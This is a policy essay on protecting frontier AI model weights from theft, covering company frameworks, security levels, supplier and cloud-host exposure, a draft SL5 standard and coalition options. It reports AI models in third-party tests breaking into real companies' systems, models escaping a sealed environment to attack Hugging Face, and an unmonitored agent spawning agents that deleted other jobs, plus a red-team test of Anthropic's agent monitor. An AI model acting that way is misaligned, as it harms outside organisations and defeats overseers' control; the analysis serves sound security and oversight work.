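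The new policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors but raise security. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying development until it can. If only one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay development.

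A company that raises its security once all the others have done so behaves like the airlines in Heal and Kunreuther's cascade. But it has to know what the others have done, and AI Lab Watch observes that an AI company cannot simply demonstrate its level of security even if it wants to. Each company will therefore reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors might never take effect, even if all of them had done enough to trigger it.

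Anthropic attaches another condition to SL4, which is that the level of protection should match the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. A coalition of American companies would therefore need to plan for Chinese state hackers. If China joined, the strongest remaining outsider might be much weaker, and SL4 might be more than the coalition needed. This assumes that a government that signs an agreement will also stop spying on the other members.

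### Nobody plans to reach SL5

AI Lab Watch thinks that even SL4 falls well short of what powerful AI will need. If outsiders can immediately steal a model that greatly accelerates AI research, its developer cannot prioritize safety without being overtaken. Developers need to start work on SL5 before they have such a model, because the work takes about two years and rushing it would probably be prohibitively expensive. SL5 would also slow research, so a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors. AI Lab Watch concludes that companies will not adopt SL5 without coordination.

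The site recommends that companies prepare so that they could switch to SL5 quickly, starting with the work that AI is least likely to speed up. It also recommends that they state what security they would choose if they had no competitors. The author acknowledges not knowing the costs in detail and relies on conversations with security specialists. Anthropic's separate list of recommendations for the industry partly provides such a statement, but it stops at SL4.

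AI Lab Watch also doubted that Anthropic was on track to stop state hackers by 2027. Anthropic's admission of August 2026 is consistent with that doubt. The company expects the task to become harder and, according to ai.rud.is, gives three reasons: its models run on a growing number of computing providers whose security varies, models improve faster than defences do, and theft becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways of obtaining a model's capabilities, such as distillation.

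A slowdown coalition that withholds its best models gives outsiders more reason to steal them. Anthropic already has an internal-only model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than its strongest released model, Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What outsiders have checked

A framework records a company's intentions, but neither frameworks nor published ratings measure how long a company would hold out against a particular attacker. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got no better than a D. The grades suggest a wide gap, but they cover safety in general and have no separate category for protecting model weights. They also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive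 company with strong defences could score badly.

More detailed reviews have mostly covered other subjects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research. A METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This exercise was closer to a security test, but its purpose was to see whether misbehaving AI could escape notice, and it did not measure whether a thief could steal the weights.

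Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one at any time. It did not do so for the August report, as thezvi notes. That report lists ten protections for model weights, including a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten and did not say which six. It has good reason not to publish its weaknesses, but without the caveats readers cannot judge how strong the protections are.

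Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to hire various outside specialists to simulate attacks on it, including insider attacks. Google says its infrastructure undergoes similar testing but does not specify in its Frontier Safety Framework who carries it out. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the move to SL2+ but found that DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to others.

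### Known losses

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice. The pages described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. Ding was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies at the time, one of which he founded. In December 2023 Google discovered what he had done. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

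The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

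Staff who move between companies cause a different kind of dispute. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the following month, and OpenAI denied wrongdoing. A federal judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged a theft or used the material. The judge allowed xAI to amend its complaint.

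If xAI and OpenAI were both in a coalition, a transfer of secrets between them would not by itself help an outsider. But both companies would then hold the secrets, and an outsider could take them from whichever one guarded them less well.

All three cases concern technical knowledge, whereas the frameworks' security levels mainly concern weights. A company could reach the level it has promised and still lose the kind of material Ding took.

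Nobody knows how many other losses there have been. Companies can report only the thefts they detect, and OpenAI's year-long silence shows that they do not always report those. The lack of any confirmed theft of frontier weights is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

Recent failures at Anthropic suggest how much a developer can miss. Models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during its tests, thezvi notes, and broke into real websites in three incidents. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident was in April 2026 and that Anthropic missed it for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. None of these incidents involved outsiders stealing model weights, which Anthropic may well monitor more closely than its tests.

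In another incident, recounted by ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on computers that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs running on the machines, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did. If the agent had copied files instead, Anthropic might not have noticed.

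## How do cloud hosts and contractors add to the exposure?

To train, test and sell its models, a developer has to give other companies some access to them. It rents computers, buys chips and software, pays for training examples, hires specialists to test unreleased models and lets chosen customers try them early. These companies have access to different things.

| Who | What they can reach |
|---|---|
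| Cloud providers and data-centre operators | The machines that hold the weights, including copies saved during training |
| Chip and hardware makers | The built-in software that runs those machines |
| Other software suppliers | Whatever passes through their software |
| Data-labelling firms | Training examples, and instructions that show what the developer wants its model to learn |
| Testing contractors | Use of unreleased models, often without the usual safeguards |
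| Early-access customers | Use of models that the public cannot get |

A thief who gets in through a host or a hardware maker might steal the weights. One who gets in through a tester or early customer can usually take less, because testers and customers send requests to a model that stays on machines they don't control. But a coalition that withholds its best models does so partly to prevent distillation, and every tester or customer who can query such a model gives outsiders another way to reach it.

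### Hosts that serve several developers

The leading developers rely on the same few cloud providers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) lists three ways the company serves Claude: directly, through Amazon's Bedrock and through Google's Vertex AI. OpenAI, whose main host had long been Microsoft, added Google's cloud to its published list of suppliers in July 2025 and announced a $38 billion agreement with Amazon that November. Later that month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

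By the end of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google each had both Anthropic and OpenAI as cloud customers. Google also trains its own frontier models, so in a coalition of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, Google would host the other two. A serious breach of Google's cloud could expose all three.

These agreements don't show where each developer keeps its most sensitive weights. A company could sell older models through three hosts and keep its unreleased ones with a single provider. A coalition would need to know where each member keeps those weights to judge how much their risks overlap.

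A developer can encrypt its weights in storage, but ordinary computers have to decrypt them to run the model, and the host controls those computers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, concludes that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. Operators therefore either treat AI training sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own protections.

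Two of the gaps relate directly to theft. The first concerns checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves regularly during a long training run so that training can resume after a fault. These copies are portable, and existing standards give too little guidance on who may open them. The second concerns the systems that operators use to start, update and repair machines remotely. An intruder who controls these systems could compromise a whole cluster.

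The paper considers only data centres with one owner and one tenant, and says that other arrangements complicate the problem. A cloud provider that serves competing developers is one such arrangement. The paper also says that few companies make specialised AI hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security. Developers might have more power if they made the same demands together.

### From a data firm to a restricted model

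In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 companies so they could repair their own systems first. A handful of people in a private online chat got access on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

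One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly found the model with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later.

Anthropic confirmed it was investigating and said it had detected no compromise beyond the vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. By that account, the group could use the model but did not have its weights. To avoid attention, the members reportedly gave it only simple jobs, such as building websites.

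A few people building websites will not erase a developer's lead. An outsider would need far more traffic to distil the model, and that traffic would be harder to hide. Anthropic counted over 16 million interactions in the distillation cases it complained about in February. But a hostile state could have used the same opening to study a withheld model's abilities or find flaws in other people's software.

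David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also claimed that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easily an online chat group had done so. His point about numbers still applies to any coalition that shares a restricted model widely.

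Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort in early April, before Bloomberg's report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the effort reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. At the end of August, however, it was still developing security practices for partners that use Mythos 5, a later model that it also supplies to them without cyber safeguards.

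Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that one hacking group compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and that another group took advantage of this to break into Mercor. The intruders allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information about the people Mercor recruits. Mercor now faces several class action lawsuits, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company.

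The breach therefore involved at least two frontier developers: Anthropic, through the information about its practices, and Meta, as a customer. It is unclear how much of the data concerned their models. A data firm's files can be valuable to an outsider even without model weights, because the examples and marking instructions a developer orders show how it is training its next model.

The sequence also shows how far a developer would have to look to find all its exposure. Anthropic could have vetted its contractor thoroughly and still been vulnerable through Mercor, and if it had vetted Mercor too, it could still have missed LiteLLM.

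Some supplier breaches are less serious. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an intruder had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that tracked use of the website for OpenAI's developer accounts. The data included some account holders' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations, passwords or payment details. The main danger was that someone could use the data to send those customers convincing fraudulent messages. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers. A coalition would waste much of its effort if it scrutinized Mixpanel as closely as a cloud host.

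### One tester and four developers

Irregular, a security firm, tests unreleased models for several competing developers. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI reached the internet during its tests and broke into real companies' systems. Nobody stole any weights, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that its customers' systems were breached or their data leaked. The incidents matter to a coalition because one contractor's mistake affected four developers.

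Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. In one test, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. The models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic initially managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

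When one of Meta's models broke into another company, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular called this "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, as Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Google at the end of July, and Google told the companies, but it confirmed the incidents publicly only in September, after the Wall Street Journal found out. Google's reason was that its model had done no damage, according to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

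The Irish Times also links Irregular, apparently by mistake, to the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, describes OpenAI's incident at Irregular as a separate case, which OpenAI reported on 4 August. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the Hugging Face attack, in which the models broke out of a sealed environment, from its own incidents at Irregular, where the connection was already open.

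Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario. That fits the shared company name but not all of Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. The open internet connection is a more likely common cause.

Each developer had little chance of spotting the fault by looking at its own tests. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found break-ins in six. A fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). A scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic confirmed that all four came from tests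 built by the same partner.

One advantage of sharing a contractor was that a discovery by one customer could help the rest. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and on 27 July told Irregular what it had found. Irregular disabled the test, searched its logs and informed other customers. If each developer had used a different tester with the same fault, Anthropic's discovery would have led to repairs only in its own tests. But the other developers depended on Irregular to pass the warning on, and a contractor that owes confidentiality to several competitors may hesitate to do so. Irregular says it delayed its public account until all the customers concerned had commented.

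Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices. By default, testers must now seal the test off from the internet, check the seal before every evaluation, and watch the model in real time so that they can stop it. Anthropic acknowledged that its security effort in the spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

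Testers deserve this attention because they often work with the most dangerous version of a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting models inside AI companies, argues that versions without safeguards, which developers use for research and testing, need stronger protection than the models the public can use. The essay rates the security of frontier developers at roughly SL3 overall. That rating is generous to Anthropic, which does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, and it does not show whether the developers' contractors reach the same level.

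### A supplier in the three-developer example

In the earlier example, developers A and B each had a 5% chance of a theft in any year and C had a 30% chance, so the coalition's chance of at least one theft was 36.8%. Suppose all three also use the same cloud host, which has a 10% chance each year of a breach that exposes all their models. This figure is invented, like the others. The coalition now avoids a theft only if all three developers avoid one and the host avoids a breach. The chance of that is 0.632 × 0.90, or 56.9%, so the chance of at least one theft rises to 43.1%.

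| | Without the shared host | With the shared host |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| C improves to 5% | 14.3% | 22.8% |
| All three improve to 1% | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| The developers' own systems never fail | 0% | 10% |

The host adds about six percentage points to the risk at first, and nearly ten once all three developers are well protected. A coalition in the first row's position should still start with C. By the third row, most of the remaining risk comes from the host, so further security work inside the developers can reduce the total very little.

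No member can remove this part of the risk alone. If A moves its model to a perfectly safe place, a breach of the host still exposes the models of B and C. When the three models are equally good, the outsider gains as much from that breach as before, so the coalition's risk stays at 43.1%, even if B leaves too. The risk falls only when the last member leaves or the host improves its security. Meta's decision to pause its contracts with Mercor was sensible for Meta, but it did not protect the data of any developer that stayed.

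A shared host also does more harm when the models are unequal. If the models are worth 12, 10 and 3 months to a thief, adding the host raises the thief's expected gain from 1.89 months to 2.90. That is an increase of more than half, although the chance of a theft rises by only about a sixth. The gain rises faster because a breach of the host always gives the thief A's model, the best of the three.

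For the same reason, a thief who makes one attempt a year and chooses the best target would now ignore C, because the host offers an expected gain of 1.2 months (10% of 12) and C offers only 0.9. Under a common ceiling, where all three models are worth 12 months, C becomes the best target again at 3.6. If C then cuts the thief's chance of success to 5%, the host becomes the weakest link, even though it never signed the agreement.

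These figures assume that a breach of the host exposes everything. Mixpanel had no access to models, and an intruder inside a large cloud provider might reach one customer but not another. The 10% figure applies only to a breach that exposes every member's weights, which is much rarer than a breach in general.

### Are the large hosts safer than the developers?

Sharing a supplier can be safer than using separate ones, because separate suppliers give a thief more places to try and one success is enough. If each host had an independent 10% chance of a breach, the coalition's chance of at least one theft would be 53.9% with A, B and C on separate hosts, compared with 43.1% with all three on one host.

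A large cloud provider may also protect weights better than a developer. It has run data centres for much longer than most AI companies have existed, and it can spread the cost of specialists and guarded buildings over many customers. Suppose C's high risk comes mainly from its own badly run systems, and moving to the shared host cuts that risk from 30% to 5%. The coalition's total risk then falls from 36.8% to 22.8%, even with the host's 10% included. The move would lower the total as long as the host's own risk was below about 26%.

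How much a move to a cloud host helps depends on where the developer's weakness is. A host can guard the buildings and machines, but the developer still decides which employees and contractors may use them. Renting more secure computers would not have prevented the intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 or stopped a contractor's employee from sharing access to Mythos Preview.

Even the largest cloud hosts can fail to keep out hackers linked to states, the attackers a slowdown coalition worries about most. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. However, the hackers took email, and one case cannot establish how well any provider guards model weights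 today.

A host that holds several frontier models is also a more valuable target than any single developer, so a state would probably put more effort into attacking it. The 10% might rise once a coalition had gathered all its models in one place.

Developers use several hosts because they need more computing power than any one provider readily supplies. Anthropic has said that security varies across its growing number of providers. If a developer places the same model with three hosts, each with an independent 10% chance of losing it, the chance that at least one loses it is 27.1%. The developer's security depends heavily on the least secure host, however good the best one is.

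So the reply is persuasive for a poorly protected developer that worries mainly about criminals and moves to a single well-run host. It is much weaker for a coalition trying to keep out a state, if each member spreads its models over several providers.

Confidential computing would reduce the need to trust the host. It keeps weights and data inside a protected part of the chip while the model runs, so the machine's owner cannot read them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and experts, consulted through interviews and a workshop, ranked it fourth among the most important areas for work on AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells testing and auditing to frontier developers, though not the chips this would need. If confidential computing worked reliably at the scale of a frontier model, a breach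 of the host would no longer expose every customer's weights. Developers would instead depend on the chip makers, which are even fewer than the hosts.

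## What would a shared security baseline require?

A shared security baseline is a minimum set of protections that every coalition member and its suppliers must have in place. To write one, the members have to agree on which attackers it should stop, what it should protect, and how far it should extend to their suppliers. Their own frameworks differ on these points.

The most detailed candidate is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1) from the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 on how developers could reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. Security engineers from frontier developers took part in the work. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are thanked in the acknowledgements, with a note that this does not mean they endorse the draft.

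### An attacker with a billion dollars

The draft assumes an operation by one of the world's most capable states. It would be comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything published, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft focuses mainly on a developer close to fully automating AI research, because other governments would have strong reasons to copy or sabotage its models.

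The draft protects model weights, along with research and software that would help an outsider build a comparable model. It also covers the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could corrupt, and the model's outputs, which an outsider could use for distillation. Under the draft, each developer decides how capable a model must be before the rules apply, but a coalition would need a common threshold.

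The Task Force wrote the standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many entries in the catalogue leave blanks for each organisation to fill in. One entry requires two people's approval for whichever actions the organisation chooses. The Task Force keeps that wording in the overlay and tells developers to apply it above all to operations on protected models and their encryption keys. At least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted staff. Organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what SL5 adds, and members of a coalition could compare their protections entry by entry.

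Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. A developer that met all of it would still need many other protections. Later versions will take most of these from existing US rules for high-security systems.

### Buildings, networks, chips, staff and suppliers

Developers would keep protected models in rooms that follow the US rules for handling intelligence secrets. These rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling. They also have shielding against electronic emissions and interlocking doors at every entrance. Staff could not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. A developer worried only about theft of weights and keys could apply fewer of these rules than one that also feared sabotage or theft of its methods, so a coalition would have to decide which of these threats it wants to prevent.

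Protected models would run on a network with no internet connection. Their weights would stay in sealed-off areas of that network called Weight Enclaves, each in a single facility, where only code that the developer has tested and signed can run. Hardware would limit how much data can leave an enclave per second. The draft leaves the limit to each developer, but suppose, for illustration, that it is one megabyte per second and that a model's weights fill five terabytes. A thief who used the whole connection unnoticed would need 58 days to copy the weights, or about 19 months if the limit were a tenth as high. But even at the lower limit, the thief could copy a ten-megabyte description of the training method in less than two minutes, so protecting methods depends on the other measures.

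Customers could not reach a model on this network over the internet, so the developer would have to keep its best model for internal use, which a coalition may want anyway to prevent distillation. Training a model across several sites would be harder because enclaves are not allowed to connect to one another directly. The developer would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible.

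AI chips would have to keep a model's data out of reach of their host computer, even if an intruder controls that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to build, and AI developers have to ask for them before the chip's design is final.

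The draft sorts staff into five levels according to what they can access. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the two highest levels, the employer also interviews the employee and people who know them. Employees at the middle level must report foreign contacts, and those at the top level accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only top-level staff may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and they must do so in pairs. These rules are much stricter than Anthropic's current standard, under which the company does not count on stopping sophisticated insiders.

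Suppliers would face regular assessments against common criteria, and contracts would pass the security requirements down to subcontractors. Developers would also look into their suppliers' suppliers, several steps away. A rule that covered only direct contractors would have missed LiteLLM, the tool whose compromise led to the breach at Mercor. The draft treats outside data as a supply too. Developers would hold it in a separate area and screen it for content meant to corrupt their models, although, according to the draft, no one can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker.

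### What companies cannot do alone

Private employers cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues describe their staff rules as the closest that private companies can feasibly get to government clearances, and leave open whether the rules are enough. Companies might need classified contracts, information from the authorities or new legal powers. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely an employer can monitor staff. The draft also lacks an equivalent form of screening for foreign citizens and overseas offices so far, which a coalition with members in several countries would need from the start.

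Governments also have equipment that private companies normally cannot get, such as the strongest approved network encryption devices. A US programme that certifies trustworthy chip factories is open only to companies with government contracts. Officials normally accredit rooms for intelligence secrets, but under the draft a company's own security chief would certify them. The authors question whether self-certification gives enough assurance, and a rival in the same coalition would have even more reason to doubt it.

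The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. But *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a description of the project by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that, on the present course, AI research will probably reach the thresholds for automation before anyone reaches SL5. The draft standard notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

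The coalition in the first example planned to hold its ceiling for six months. If its members had already built every room and bought every chip, and decided on the first day to activate SL5, they might finish just as the slowdown ended. A coalition that hadn't prepared could not use SL5 in a short slowdown. A longer slowdown would give members more time to build it before they automated their research, but it would also give outsiders more time to steal what members had before SL5 was in place.

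A coalition that starts sooner therefore needs a lower initial baseline. NIST is writing voluntary overlays for AI, and its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's moderate set of protections. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from the catalogue's high-impact set instead and adapting it to AI training. A coalition could adopt one of these sets now and agree on dates for moving towards SL5. This would not keep out China at first, but it would help a member with poor ordinary security, and members could order chips and buildings in time to meet the dates.

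The developers could also write the commitments into their own policies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that frontier companies do this jointly. The SL5 Task Force may eventually supply a common text. Its plans include working with NIST and developers on voluntary industry standards, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

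### Rules and agreements that already exist

Companies and governments have produced several partial baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets its members share information about threats. The European Union has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the largest developers, and Anthropic has proposed a federal law. The White House Accord commits six companies to layers of internal and outside control.

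| | Does it set a level of security? | Does it reach suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No, members share information | Only cloud hosts that are members |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly; each developer sets a goal that must cover insiders and attackers outside government | Only through the developer, for example by background checks on contractors |
| SB 53 | No, developers publish their practices | No |
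| RAISE Act | No, developers publish their practices | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | No fixed level, but a duty to match protection to the possible harm | Yes, evaluators and others with privileged access |
| White House Accord | No | No |

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. It covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempted unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside it, starting with other frontier developers. This would matter to a coalition that included xAI, which is not a member.

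In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, in which Chinese competitors extract results from their models in breach of the terms of service. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported this from unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed its part, and the other two companies declined to comment. Cooperation makes sense because a distiller blocked by one company can turn to another with a similar model. The developer worst at spotting distillers gains the most from the others' warnings, but the Forum does not oblige it to act on them.

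The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The security rules apply to developers of the most capable models, who must state which attackers they mean to stop and choose protections to match. The minimum is close to RAND's SL3, although the Code leaves much of the detail to the developer. A model is exempt from these rules if anyone can already download a more capable one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included no major Chinese developer. The EU's AI Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for these models and the infrastructure they run on, so Meta must still comply and show in some other way that it does.

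SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and to follow what they publish. Anthropic describes its protection of weights in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. But a developer that published a modest plan and followed it would also comply. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same approach.

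California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model and quietly used it for research, which is the loss the coalition most fears, the law would not require the developer to tell anyone.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would also have to maintain a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", give the agency details on request, and test their defences against outsiders and insiders. Evaluators and other parties with access to dangerous versions of a model, including a testing contractor such as Irregular, would need security to match.

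The proposal does not set a level of protection. The penalties it lists are mainly for failing to evaluate models, publish a framework, report incidents or tell the truth, and none is for poor security. Under the proposal, a model could be blocked if its evaluations are missing or inadequate, or if it is found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether weak protection of an unreleased model would ever be grounds for blocking it.

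Two other proposals each go further in one respect. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require companies that host and run models, including cloud providers, to secure their systems, along with developers and users. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. This comes closest to a common level set by law, but the hazards it covers are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A coalition would also want the levels to reflect how much of its lead a theft would destroy.

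### A member that cannot meet the baseline

Suppose developer C from the earlier example cannot meet the baseline. A and B each have a 5% chance of a theft in any year, and C has a 30% chance. All three have reached a common ceiling, and a thief would gain 12 months from any of their models. The coalition can exclude C, pay for its security, move its weights to a stronger member, or restrict what it may train. The table extends the example with further invented numbers and leaves out the shared cloud host.

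| What happens to C | Chance of at least one theft | Thief's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 36.8% | 4.4 months |
| It is outside the coalition and its model improves to 15 months | 36.8% | 5.3 months |
| A subsidy brings its risk down to 5% | 14.3% | 1.7 months |
| A hosts its weights, and C's own systems add no risk | 9.8% | 1.2 months |
| A hosts its weights, but C's own systems still add a 10% risk | 18.8% | 2.3 months |
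| It may train only a model worth 3 months | 36.8% | 2.0 months |

Excluding C does not stop a thief from breaking into it. C also no longer has to respect the ceiling, so its model may become more valuable than anything the coalition has. In the table, this raises the thief's expected gain and puts C ahead of the companies that slowed down. Exclusion makes sense for a developer whose models are too weak to matter and will remain so. Threatening to exclude a stronger developer may be useful if membership brings something it wants, but carrying out the threat makes the coalition worse off.

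A subsidy reduces the expected gain by more than half while keeping C in the agreement. A and B have a reason to pay, because a theft at C would hurt them too. But they would be paying a competitor, and other members might delay their own security work in the hope of similar help. A subsidy also takes effect slowly when C needs new buildings or chips.

Funding security designs that every member can use would reduce the temptation to wait for help. Protection is a weakest-link problem, but research into it is closer to a best-shot problem, because one member's good design can serve all of them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme on the security of hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that companies and the US government could reach SL5 if they decided they needed it. If public money funded such work, A and B would not have to finance a rival directly,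 although each developer would still have to implement the results.

Moving C's weights to A could be faster. It can also reduce the risk more than the subsidy would, because a thief has one fewer place to attack. The benefit depends on whether a thief could still get the weights through C's employees or systems. C would also keep its research results and training methods, which a thief could still steal. And C would have to trust a competitor with its most valuable asset. Such trust is possible, since Google already hosts Anthropic's models while competing with it. But a customer can leave a cloud host more easily than a coalition member could leave the only host its partners accept. Confidential computing would make the arrangement easier to accept if it could keep A from reading the weights.

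Restricting C to a weaker model leaves the chance of a theft at 36.8% but makes the most likely theft much less harmful. The coalition needs no new buildings and can start immediately. C bears nearly all of the cost, since it has to sell a weaker product than its competitors while they decide whether its security is good enough. It might prefer to leave, which would have the same result as excluding it. C would be more likely to stay if the restriction ended automatically once C met published security requirements, and if the coalition helped C meet them.

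For a slowdown that begins soon, I expect a restriction combined with a subsidy to be the most workable choice. The restriction reduces the possible damage while C improves its security, and the subsidy helps C improve enough for the restriction to be lifted. If C already had a model at the ceiling, the coalition could use hosting instead, because limiting future training would not make that model less valuable to a thief.

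### Antitrust law and the cartel charge

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a coalition's legal risk would depend on what its members agree to. Sharing warnings about attackers carries the least risk. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies still want more certainty. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the Frontier Model Forum's director asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow them to share (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

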